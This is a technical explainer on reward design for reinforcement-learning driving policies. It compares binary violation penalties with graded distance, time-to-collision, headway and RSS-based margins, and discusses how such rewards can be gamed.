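# Distance-to-violation rewards in autonomous driving and how they can be gamed

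## What are a driving reward, an operating constraint and a distance to violation?

A distance-to-violation reward scores an automated driving system during training by how far the vehicle is from breaking a limit, such as the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead or the edge of the lane, and not only by whether it has broken it. Engineers who train driving systems by trial and error have to score every moment of a drive. For each limit, they can subtract a fixed amount only when the vehicle crosses it, or they can lower the score gradually as the vehicle gets closer. Many designers prefer the gradual version because it gives the learning algorithm feedback before the vehicle breaks the limit. However, training can sometimes raise this score without making the system drive well.

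### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error. Time is divided into steps, perhaps ten per second, and at each step the program receives a description of the situation, called the *state*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) finds that for simple tasks such as following another car, a few physical quantities often suffice, including the car's speed, its speed relative to the vehicle ahead and the distance between the two. The program then picks an *action*, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. The next state depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The rule for picking actions is called the *policy*. In practice it is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an action or a probability for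 each possible action.

After every step the program receives a *reward*, a single number that depends on the state, the action and the state that followed. Adding up the rewards over a drive gives the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and at ten steps per second, 100 steps is only ten seconds of driving. For tasks with a definite end, such as a drive, the usual view is that the problem itself should have no discount (γ = 1). Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) report in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that nearly all the driving papers they examined discount anyway, because it helps deep networks learn. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so a good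 policy may give up some reward now, for instance by braking, to get more later.

In *imitation learning*, the program has no score and instead learns to reproduce what an expert did in recordings of expert driving. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, credit this method with good use of data early on, but it has weaknesses once the car drives by itself. Small errors carry the car into situations that the experts never got into, where the errors compound, and the recordings contain few of the rare moments that matter most for safety. With reinforcement learning, the program can practise those moments, but it may need millions of interactions and would crash a real car too often, so most of the practice happens in simulators. Developers often combine the methods, using imitation to produce a competent starting policy and reinforcement learning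 to refine it towards aims such as safety margins and comfort, which recordings express poorly.

### A car behind a truck

As an example, a car follows 30 m behind a truck on a motorway at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car must keep a gap of at least 10 m. During the 60-second drive, it earns a progress reward each second equal to its speed in m/s divided by 20, so 1 per second at its present speed. A careful driver would leave much more than 10 m, which is only half a second of travel at 20 m/s, but the round number keeps the arithmetic easy.

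### Constraints and design domains

An *operating constraint* is a limit the vehicle must stay within while it drives, and it takes the form of an inequality on the vehicle's state. If *d* is the gap to the truck, the constraint in the example is *d* ≥ 10 m. Real rules often let the limit move with the situation. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving within a lane, and the text hosted by Lexploria sets the minimum following distance by a formula:

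$$d_{\min} = v \times t_{\text{front}}$$

Here *v* is the car's current speed and *t*<sub>front</sub> is a minimum time gap, so a faster car must stay further back. Constraints can also concern the car's own stability. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a policy to swerve around sudden obstacles on slippery ground, where a manoeuvre that avoids the obstacle can still make the car spin. They therefore combined the collision geometry and the car's handling limits in one function *h* of the vehicle's state *x*, and counted the state as safe when *h*(*x*) ≤ 0.

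An operating constraint is different from the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions a system is designed to operate in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016. The definition covers conditions such as weather, place, time of day and type of road. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development and testing, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. Regulation 157 contains both sorts of rule. According to the copy at MarkLines, the system it covers may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version also capped the system's speed at 60 km/h, and RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, gives 130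 km/h for the later one. These rules limit where and when the system may drive, while the rule on following distance constrains how it drives under those conditions.

A vehicle that leaves its design domain has to detect this and then either hand control back to a human or reach what the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls a minimum risk condition. Rain puts the motorway chauffeur outside its domain, even on an empty road. A vehicle that breaks a constraint inside its domain, for example by driving 5 m behind a truck on a dry day, usually has to keep driving and correct the violation. If another car cuts in and the gap becomes too short, Regulation 157 requires the system to restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency.

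### Margin, binary penalty and distance term

The *margin* is the distance to violation, that is, how far the vehicle is from breaking a constraint. For the following gap it is

$$m(s) = d(s) - d_{\min}$$

where *s* is the state. The margin is positive while the vehicle complies, zero at the limit and negative once the vehicle has broken it. The car behind the truck has a margin of 30 − 10 = 20 m. For a speed limit the margin would be the limit minus the present speed. With several obstacles around, one common formula, which *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) uses for a robot among circular obstacles, takes the distance to each obstacle's centre, subtracts its radius and keeps the smallest result, so that only the nearest edge counts. Metres are one possible unit and seconds another.

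Sign conventions differ between papers. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a "margin function" that is zero or positive outside the set of failures, which matches the convention here. Jiang and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which negative values of their function *h* indicate safety.

Three kinds of reward can now go into the truck example. Progress pays for movement, in this case per second of driving:

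$$r_{\text{progress}} = \frac{v}{20}$$

A *binary penalty* takes away a fixed amount *P* when the vehicle breaks the constraint and does nothing otherwise:

$$r_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} -P & \text{if } m(s) < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A *distance term* varies with the margin itself, through some function *f* that the designer chooses:

$$r_{\text{distance}} = f(m(s))$$

Usually *f* increases with the margin, at least over some range, so a larger margin gives more reward or a smaller penalty. The full reward is the sum of the terms the designer includes.

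Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest safety reward in driving research as a negative number for a collision and zero for everything else, so a near miss scores the same as a drive with plenty of room. They also describe a graded reward based on *time to collision*, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. The penalty is zero above a threshold time and can grow as the time shrinks below it.

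### Why driving is hard to score

Unlike a board game, driving has no rules that supply a score, and Knox and colleagues give several reasons why a reward function for driving is difficult to write. People care about many attributes of a drive, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of them and combine them into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents all have a stake in that number. The right weight for each group may differ between cities or vehicles, so one reward function may not suit every place.

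Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one driving reward serves people's interests better than another, so they devised some simple tests. One test compared an imaginary drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return. The sample is small and the functions date from 2021 or earlier, but such a basic error is hard to attribute to chance.

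Outcomes also come late. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reaches its destination, and a learning algorithm that is rewarded only at the end has trouble working out which of several thousand actions led to the result. The natural remedy is *reward shaping*, adding reward for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good outcomes. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed did this, and one of their examples is a reward for increasing the distance from other vehicles. Distance terms are usually shaping in this sense, because people want space around the car to help them arrive unhurt.

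### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward gaming

The *true objective* is what the designers want, here safe and reasonably quick travel. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that training optimises instead. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that it is often better to treat any practical reward as a proxy than as a definition of the goal, because the true objective is so hard to write down. The margin to the truck is a proxy for safety, and a good one over some range.

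*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In the standard example, exam marks normally go along with understanding, but a student under enough pressure can raise them by cheating, without understanding more.

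Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength varies from case to case. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small artificial worlds such as grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the truth, and blended the two to make proxies of varying quality. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below a peak it had reached under weaker optimisation. That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is not an estimate for driving, but it shows that the effect can arise without an elaborate set-up. Majka and El-Mhamdi use probability to study how the expected value of the goal changes as one selects for ever higher values of the proxy. When the goal and the error in the proxy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more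 than the error, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero. They call this case benign. When extreme errors are much more common, they construct an example in which the goal falls to its minimum.

*Reward gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means raising the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the true objective, or that harms it. Knox and colleagues object that the latter two terms unfairly blame the program for correctly optimising a flawed score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but the simulator has a bug or a gap, and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Falling short of the best possible policy should not by itself count as gaming, so *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition needs a threshold of true reward below which the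 label applies. Gaming is closely linked to Goodhart's law, and Karwowski and colleagues treat the pattern of early improvement followed by decline as one instance of gaming. A designer could rule out gaming in advance by using an unhackable proxy, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines as one whose expected return can never rise while the true return falls. The paper proves that, when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, essentially no proxy qualifies unless it ranks policies just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The proof shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but whether training will find it depends on the reward, the simulator and how hard the algorithm optimises.

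## Why can a penalty given only at the violation fail?

A binary penalty is easy to write and check because the designer only has to specify what counts as a violation and how much reward to subtract for it. But it makes training difficult, because a learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing what different actions earned, and for most of a drive the penalty is zero whatever the car does.

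### Different drives, same score

Suppose two cars follow the truck for 60 seconds at its speed, so each earns 60 for progress. One keeps a steady gap of 30 m. The other repeatedly lets the gap shrink to 10.1 m before recovering. Neither breaks the 10 m limit, so both finish with a return of 60, although slightly harder braking by the truck would have brought the second car's gap below 10 m.

The algorithm can still learn that short gaps are dangerous, but only after the car has broken the limit many times. Many algorithms keep a *value function*, a running estimate of the return to expect from each state. Repeated violations lower this estimate for the states that tend to come before them, such as a short gap that is closing fast, and the policy can then learn to avoid those states. A distance term, by contrast, can give a lower reward at 12 m than at 30 m from the first drive.

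A fixed penalty also does not vary with severity. A gap of 9.9 m incurs the same penalty *P* as a gap of 5 m. If the designer penalizes collisions instead, a touch at walking pace incurs the same penalty as an impact at 20 m/s. A car that can no longer avoid hitting the truck then earns no more reward by braking, even though braking may determine how badly people are hurt.

Designers can fix this fault without rewarding distance by making the penalty grow with the harm. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, has a penalty of 1000 × (*v*² + 0.5) for a collision at *v* m/s, as Knox and colleagues record it. The penalty is 1,500 at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. Of the ten reward functions their survey gives in full, six use fixed penalties for a collision, two scale the penalty with speed or damage, and two have no collision term. A scaled penalty still gives the algorithm no signal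 before the impact.

### Rare violations and noisy estimates

As training succeeds, violations become rare, and the algorithm has less and less to learn from. Suppose a policy breaks the constraint in 1 of every 1,000 drives and pays a penalty of 100 once in each such drive. With *p* for the violation rate, the mean cost per drive and its standard deviation are

$$\text{mean} = pP = 0.1, \qquad \text{SD} = P\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 3.2$$

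The standard deviation is over 30 times the mean, because 999 drives cost nothing and one costs 100. Averaging over *n* drives gives an estimate with a standard error of SD/√*n*. To bring that error down to 0.05 takes

$$n = \left(\frac{3.16}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}000$$

drives, of which about four will contain a violation. Even then the estimate is poor, since a standard error of 0.05 is half the quantity itself.

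Training also requires telling a better policy from a worse one. The policy above has a mean cost of 0.1, and one that breaks the constraint half as often, in 1 of 2,000 drives, has a mean cost of 0.05. For that difference to reach twice its standard error takes about 24,000 drives for each policy, or 400 hours at a minute per drive. A larger penalty does not help, because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. The number of drives needed also grows as violations become rarer. At 1 violation in 10,000 drives, estimating the mean cost with the same relative error takes 40,000 drives, compared with 4,000 at 1 in 1,000.

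Learning algorithms usually update the policy from a batch of recent drives. If 1 drive in 1,000 has a violation, a batch of 100 drives has about a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, no penalty in the batch discourages a change that makes more progress by driving closer to the limit.

These figures assume that the algorithm scores whole drives and samples them at their natural frequency. Developers can do better by starting simulated drives in dangerous situations, or by using a value function so that the algorithm can learn from parts of drives. A distance term addresses the same problem by making every drive provide some information about safety. Only experiments that compare rewards with and without this term can show how much it helps in practice.

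### How large should the penalty be?

The designer also has to choose *P*. For this, suppose the penalty applies to a collision with the truck, and that a collision ends the drive. If a policy collides with probability *q*, and on average halfway through the drive, its expected return is

$$60(1-q) + q(30-P) = 60 - q(30+P)$$

A car that stays parked earns 0. Driving therefore beats parking whenever *q* is below 60/(30 + *P*). The table shows this comparison for four penalties and two policies: a beginner that crashes in half its drives and a better one that crashes in 1 of 1,000.

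| Penalty *P* | Mean return, crashes in half of drives | Mean return, crashes in 1 of 1,000 | Crash rate below which driving beats parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 59.95 | any rate, even 100% |
| 100 | −5 | 59.87 | 46% |
| 1,000 | −455 | 58.97 | 5.8% |
| 60,000 | −29,955 | −0.03 | 0.1% |

At *P* = 20, a car that is certain to crash halfway still earns 10, which is more than the parked car earns. At *P* = 60,000, driving scores higher than parking only if fewer than about 1 drive in 1,000 ends in a crash. That limit is closer to what people would want, though still far too lenient. But the beginner now loses about 30,000 per drive, and its easiest improvement is to stop moving. A car that never moves gathers none of the experience it would need to drive well, so the algorithm may never learn to drive carefully, even though careful driving would earn more than standing still.

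Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward function. They think a good starting policy or carefully designed shaping could overcome it. They also note that the penalty that works in training depends on how well the current policy drives, so it would have to rise as the policy improves, whereas the reward that defines the task should stay the same. They suggest fixing the true penalty first, then starting training with a much smaller one and raising it step by step to the true value. At that point, the best policy is again the one the designer intended. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result. Constrained optimisation instead sets an acceptable violation rate and adjusts the penalty during training to meet it, so the designer doesn't have to choose the penalty.

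*DriveMind* (2025), which proposes a driving reward built with vision-language models, describes a baseline whose only reward is a binary penalty for collisions. When trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the baseline settled at a speed near zero. Standing still is an optimal policy under this reward because the car gains nothing by making progress. The case shows that a collision penalty needs to be balanced by something else, such as a reward for progress, but it doesn't show how often a car trained with both would still stop moving.

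Negative rewards can also have the opposite effect and encourage a car to crash early. Suppose a car receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches its destination, and has not yet learned how to get there. Waiting out a 60-second drive gives a total of −60, while crashing immediately ends the drive with a total of −*P*. If *P* = 50, crashing gives the higher total. The documentation of highway-env, a collection of simple driving simulators from the Farama Foundation, gives this as its reason for forbidding negative rewards and rescaling all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. It also justifies the rescaling by saying that shifting all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but this holds only if every drive has the same length. When a crash can cut a drive short, adding a positive constant at every step favours longer drives, which is why the shift discourages early crashes.

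### What Knox and colleagues found

The survey by Knox and colleagues shows how researchers handled these choices in the field's early years. It covers 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the team could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues on automated driving. The team studied ten of them closely and wrote to their authors for details the papers left out.

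Among the seven of nine reward functions that ranked the halfway crash above the parked car, some had collision penalties that were tiny compared with the reward for driving. CIRL, a 2018 method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, gave the car a reward equal to its speed in km/h ten times per second, or 600 per second at 60 km/h. Hitting a pedestrian subtracted 100, which the car could regain in one sixth of a second at that speed. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, now a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues read its damage scale as running from 0 to 1, which makes the penalty for a total wreck 0.00002. On a 1 km route, the halfway crash then returns 501 and the parked car 0. They had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the ordering.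 One of the seven reward functions comes from a racing game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

The two remaining reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues put a harder question to them: how safe does driving have to be before it beats staying parked? They looked for the *indifference point*, the probability *p* of a successful drive at which the gamble of driving is worth exactly as much as not moving:

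$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For a 2018 study of crossing intersections by Isele and colleagues, the three returns are −1 for the parked car, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for the crash. Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes in 16% of its attempts. Each attempt covers about 20 m. Counting the half-length drives that end in a crash, the car would travel 0.11 km per collision. The other reward function belongs to LeTS-Drive, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for it, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which does lead to the published result.)

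For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between police-reported collisions, then divided that distance by 37 to estimate the figure for a legally drunk teenager. None of the nine reward functions required driving more safely than that. Even under the strictest, LeTS-Drive, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. The comparison is rough because it sets average driving on real roads against short simulated tasks in crowds and at intersections, where each kilometre is far more dangerous, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

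These comparisons are two of the eight checks the paper proposes for any reward function. In the 2023 journal version, failure on the first five checks counts as a fault in the reward, and failure on the last three counts as a warning.

| Check | What to look for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how the car drives, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 of these studied closely discussed a guarantee |
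| Preference ordering | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 placed the crash above the parked car |
| Risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts too many crashes | None of 9 demanded more than the drunk teenager's safety |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | All 10 lacked at least one |
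| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy looks good | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions | Only 1 of 10 papers gave them all |

The milder loophole comes from a racing study whose reward included a term for staying near the middle of the track. The researchers reported that the cars always tried to stay there and so missed the best racing line. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, only this one discussed such a side effect. Knox and colleagues suspect that catastrophic loopholes were absent because designers who tune by trial and error notice them and change the reward.

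Trial and error may also help explain the weak collision penalties. A designer who tests a reward on a half-trained policy will find that a heavy penalty stops the car from moving, and will lower it until the car drives. By the arithmetic above, that penalty is much too light for a fully trained policy. Knox and colleagues add that designers probably train longer after settling on a reward, so the final policy has more opportunity to exploit a penalty that nobody tested at that stage. They know of no research on the consequences.

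### Has practice changed?

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers and counted the terms in their rewards. Collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre are among the most common. Terms for safety margins around other road users are much rarer. The review cites only a handful of studies for time gaps to the vehicle ahead, time to collision, safe following distance or near misses with pedestrians. It still lists sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems.

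So the usual reward in this literature scores the car's position in its lane at every step, but penalises it for other vehicles mostly when it hits one. This is odd, because driving half a metre from a lorry is usually more dangerous than driving half a metre off-centre. One likely reason is convenience, since the position of the lane centre is always available in a simulator, while a useful margin to moving traffic is harder to define. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also reports that the safety part of driving rewards is commonly a sparse penalty at collision, and argues that this is too simple for real traffic.

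Newer papers mostly follow the same pattern. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards progress and speed at every step, subtracts for distance from the lane centre, and gives a fixed penalty at the end for crashing or leaving the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one policy with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. A second policy's reward adds terms for comfort, speed and lane alignment, and its collision penalty is six times as large. Neither reward has a term for the distance to other vehicles.

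Developers of large models that plan a path directly from camera images may be shifting toward graded rewards. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of how developers refine such models after their initial training, lists time to collision as an input to rule-based rewards, along with collisions, leaving the road, progress and smoothness. A reward that uses time to collision may still not be graded, since a designer can set a threshold that turns it into another pass-or-fail test.

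None of these works repeats the test with the crashed and the parked car. Delavari and colleagues count which reward terms appear but not their weights, and their sample mixes older and newer papers. Collision penalties remain standard and graded margins to traffic remain uncommon in CARLA research, but nobody seems to know whether today's penalties are better calibrated than those of 2017 to 2020.

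### The case for the binary penalty

The binary penalty is popular partly because it follows standard advice on reward design. Russell and Norvig, in their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, and Sutton and Barto, in theirs on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward what they want to achieve and not how they think the system should achieve it. Knox and colleagues condense the advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A collision is an outcome that people want to avoid for its own sake, while a large gap is a means of avoiding it, and means can be wrong in particular situations. For example, one reward function in their survey penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

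A binary penalty also adds at most zero to the reward, and any drive without a violation reaches that maximum. A car 100 m behind the truck earns no more from it than a car 30 m behind, so the penalty gives the policy no incentive to keep falling back. A distance term that keeps rising with the gap does create that incentive.

A policy may learn to keep a safe gap without any reward for it. The highway-env documentation from the Farama Foundation makes this argument for its simple reward, which in most of the environments consists of a speed term and a collision term. The vehicle ahead might brake at any time, so keeping a distance is the best way to avoid the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that following the truck at 12 m leads to a violation in 1 of 50 drives, because the truck sometimes brakes hard, and that following at 30 m leads to one in 5,000. With *P* = 100, the mean penalties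 are 2 and 0.02 per drive. Progress is the same at either distance, so keeping 30 m earns more reward. Dropping back to 60 m could reduce the mean penalty by at most another 0.02, which even a slight loss of progress would outweigh. The reward therefore leads to a gap just wide enough to make violations rare, without the designer having to specify the distance.

The documentation presents this as a design principle and reports no experiment testing it. The argument also depends on the simulation. If the simulated truck never brakes, a 10.1 m gap is as good as a 30 m gap, so training does not favor the longer one. If the truck brakes less often or less sharply than real trucks do, the policy will learn a gap that is too short for real roads. The penalty must also be large enough to matter, and training must include enough violations for the algorithm to distinguish an expected penalty of 2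 from one of 0.02. That is easy early in training, when violations are common, but much harder when the algorithm must distinguish 1 violation in 1,000 drives from 1 in 2,000.

The argument is also stronger for collisions and red lights, where the violation is itself the event to avoid, than for the 10 m gap behind the truck, where nobody is hurt at 9.9 m. The gap rule is already a proxy for safety, so a binary penalty on it rewards a means to safety just as a distance term does, except that the penalty starts abruptly at a chosen threshold.

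The binary penalty is most convincing when a fast simulator contains realistic surprises, training starts from a policy that can already drive, and the constraint describes real harm. Outside those conditions, even supporters of simple rewards use distance. In highway-env's parking task, the car has to stop at a specific position and angle, which an untrained car would almost never do by chance. The designers replaced the speed term with a measure of how far the car's position, speed and heading are from the goal.

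## How is the distance to a violation measured and turned into a reward?

A designer who wants a graded reward has to choose how to measure the distance to a violation and how to turn that measurement into reward. The choice of measure can change whether a situation counts as a violation. If a car is 30 m behind a truck and both are moving at 20 m/s, a fixed minimum gap of 10 m gives a margin of +20 m, while a formula that allows for reaction time and braking gives about −10 m.

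### Metres to the nearest object

The most direct measure is physical distance. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used it to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their team, based largely at the self-driving company Waymo, relied on imitation to teach the policy normal driving, so the reward only had to cover safety. It is the sum of two terms:

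$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\ 0), \qquad R_{\text{off-road}} = \operatorname{clip}(-1 - e,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here *d* is the shortest distance in metres between the outlines of the car and the nearest other vehicle. The position *e* is measured from the nearest road edge and is negative on the road and positive off it. The "clip" function keeps the result between −2 and 0. The 1 in each formula makes the penalty start 1 m before contact or before the edge.

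A car that passes 3 m from a parked van gets a reward of 0, and one that passes 0.4 m from it gets −0.6. The rewards are the same at those distances inside the road edge. Half a metre beyond the edge the reward is −1.5, and from 1 m beyond the edge it stays at −2.

The distance between two outlines cannot fall below zero, so the penalty for contact is at most 1 per step, whether it is a scrape or a head-on crash. A step well off the road carries twice that penalty. At the recordings' 15 steps per second, a car that drives for one second at 0.4 m from a row of parked cars receives a total penalty of 9, the same as for nine steps of contact. How the penalty for a near miss compares with that for a crash therefore depends on how long each lasts and whether the crash ends the drive.

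This measure suits slow city driving, where objects are close on every side, but it doesn't account for speed. At 20 m/s, a car 1.1 m behind the truck and one 30 m behind it both get zero. A 10 m offset would distinguish the two, but the car would then lose reward for every parked vehicle it passed.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a reciprocal penalty, which needs no offset, in *LA-RL*, a system for motorway driving. They subtract a constant divided by the distance. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 0.01 at 100 m, 0.1 at 10 m, 1 at 1 m and 10 at 0.1 m. It never reaches zero and grows without limit near contact, although a scaling function then keeps the whole reward between −1 and 1. They apply the penalty to the vehicle ahead, the vehicle ahead in the target lane during a lane change, the neighbours alongside and the nearest vehicle in any direction. The vehicle ahead is often also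 the nearest one, and then counts twice. Knox and colleagues warn against this kind of redundancy in their list of checks.

### Seconds instead of metres

Measures in seconds bring speed into the calculation. For a car at speed *v*, a gap *d* behind a truck at speed *u*, time to collision is

$$\text{TTC} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{v-u} & \text{if } v > u \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

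If a car doing 20 m/s is 10 m behind a truck doing 15 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. If both do 20 m/s, the gap is not closing and TTC is infinite, however small the gap. At half a metre, though, the car would hit the truck about 0.35 seconds after the truck began braking at 8 m/s². Even if the car is closing that half-metre gap at 0.1 m/s, TTC is still 5 seconds. The formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, but the main danger of following closely is that the truck will brake.

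Designers often take the logarithm of TTC so that the penalty steepens as the time runs out. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, use

$$f_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases} \log(\text{TTC}/2) & \text{if } 0 \le \text{TTC} \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With natural logarithms this gives 0 at 2 seconds, −0.69 at 1 second and −3.0 at 0.1 seconds, and it falls without limit as TTC approaches zero. *Balancing Progress and Safety* has a bounded version:

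$$P_{\text{TTC}} = -\log_{10}\left[\max\left(0.1,\ \min\left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{7},\ 1\right)\right)\right]$$

This penalty is 0 from 7 seconds upwards, 0.30 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. It stops rising below 0.7 seconds, so it gives the algorithm no further signal there, but its fixed range from 0 to 1 makes it easy to weight against other terms. The paper uses it at junctions, where vehicles approach from the side and a single gap in the lane is not very informative. It draws a circle around each vehicle and calculates when the circles would touch, pessimistically assuming that both vehicles accelerate towards each other.

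*Time headway* is how long the car would take to reach the truck's present position. Braoui and colleagues measure to the truck's front, so its length *L* counts:

$$H = \frac{d + L}{v}$$

Behind a 12 m truck, the 30 m gap gives a headway of 2.1 seconds. They reward headway with a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, whose parameters come from 1,341 recorded episodes of people following another vehicle:

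$$f_{\text{headway}}(H) \approx \frac{0.914}{H}\, e^{-2.62\,(\ln H - 0.423)^2}$$

The reward curve peaks at 1.26 seconds with a value of 0.66 and drops to 0.07 at half a second and 0.02 at 4 seconds, so a car gains nothing by falling far back.

That preferred distance is doubtful behind a long vehicle. At 20 m/s, the curve peaks at a gap of 21 m behind a 4.5 m car but only 13 m behind the 12 m truck. In the truck example, the 30 m gap earns 0.33, while a 10 m gap, right at the limit, earns 0.63. The curve describes how people follow other vehicles, and a designer may want the car to follow them differently.

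Headway also doesn't depend on the truck's speed. If the truck is standing still 30 m ahead, headway is still 2.1 seconds, but TTC drops to 1.5. Braoui and colleagues therefore combine the two, using 2*f*<sub>TTC</sub> + 3*f*<sub>headway</sub> when the passenger asks for fast driving. For comfortable driving, they halve the headway weight and penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. During steady following, the TTC term is zero, so the headway term alone determines the gap.

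In their review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to headway and distance because a small TTC requires an immediate response, while a small gap may be harmless, as in a slow queue. This is a good reason to penalise a low TTC, but it does not show that a high TTC is safe.

### A distance that allows for braking

A better measure for the truck example would take in the gap, both speeds and the chance that the truck brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They define a following distance as safe if the car can avoid a collision in a specific worst case. The truck brakes as hard as the model allows. The car accelerates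 during its reaction time, and then brakes only as hard as the model guarantees. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{u^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* the car's highest acceleration during it, *b*<sub>min</sub> the gentlest braking the car will apply afterwards and *b*<sub>max</sub> the hardest braking expected of the truck. The bracket with the plus sign turns negative results into zero.

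Take *v* = *u* = 20 m/s, *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s². In the half-second before it reacts, the car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. Braking from 21 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 55.125 m, and the truck stops within 25 m. So

$$d_{\min} = 10.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

The margin at a 30 m gap is then 30 − 40.4 = −10.4 m. In the worst case, the car would hit the stationary truck at about 9 m/s.

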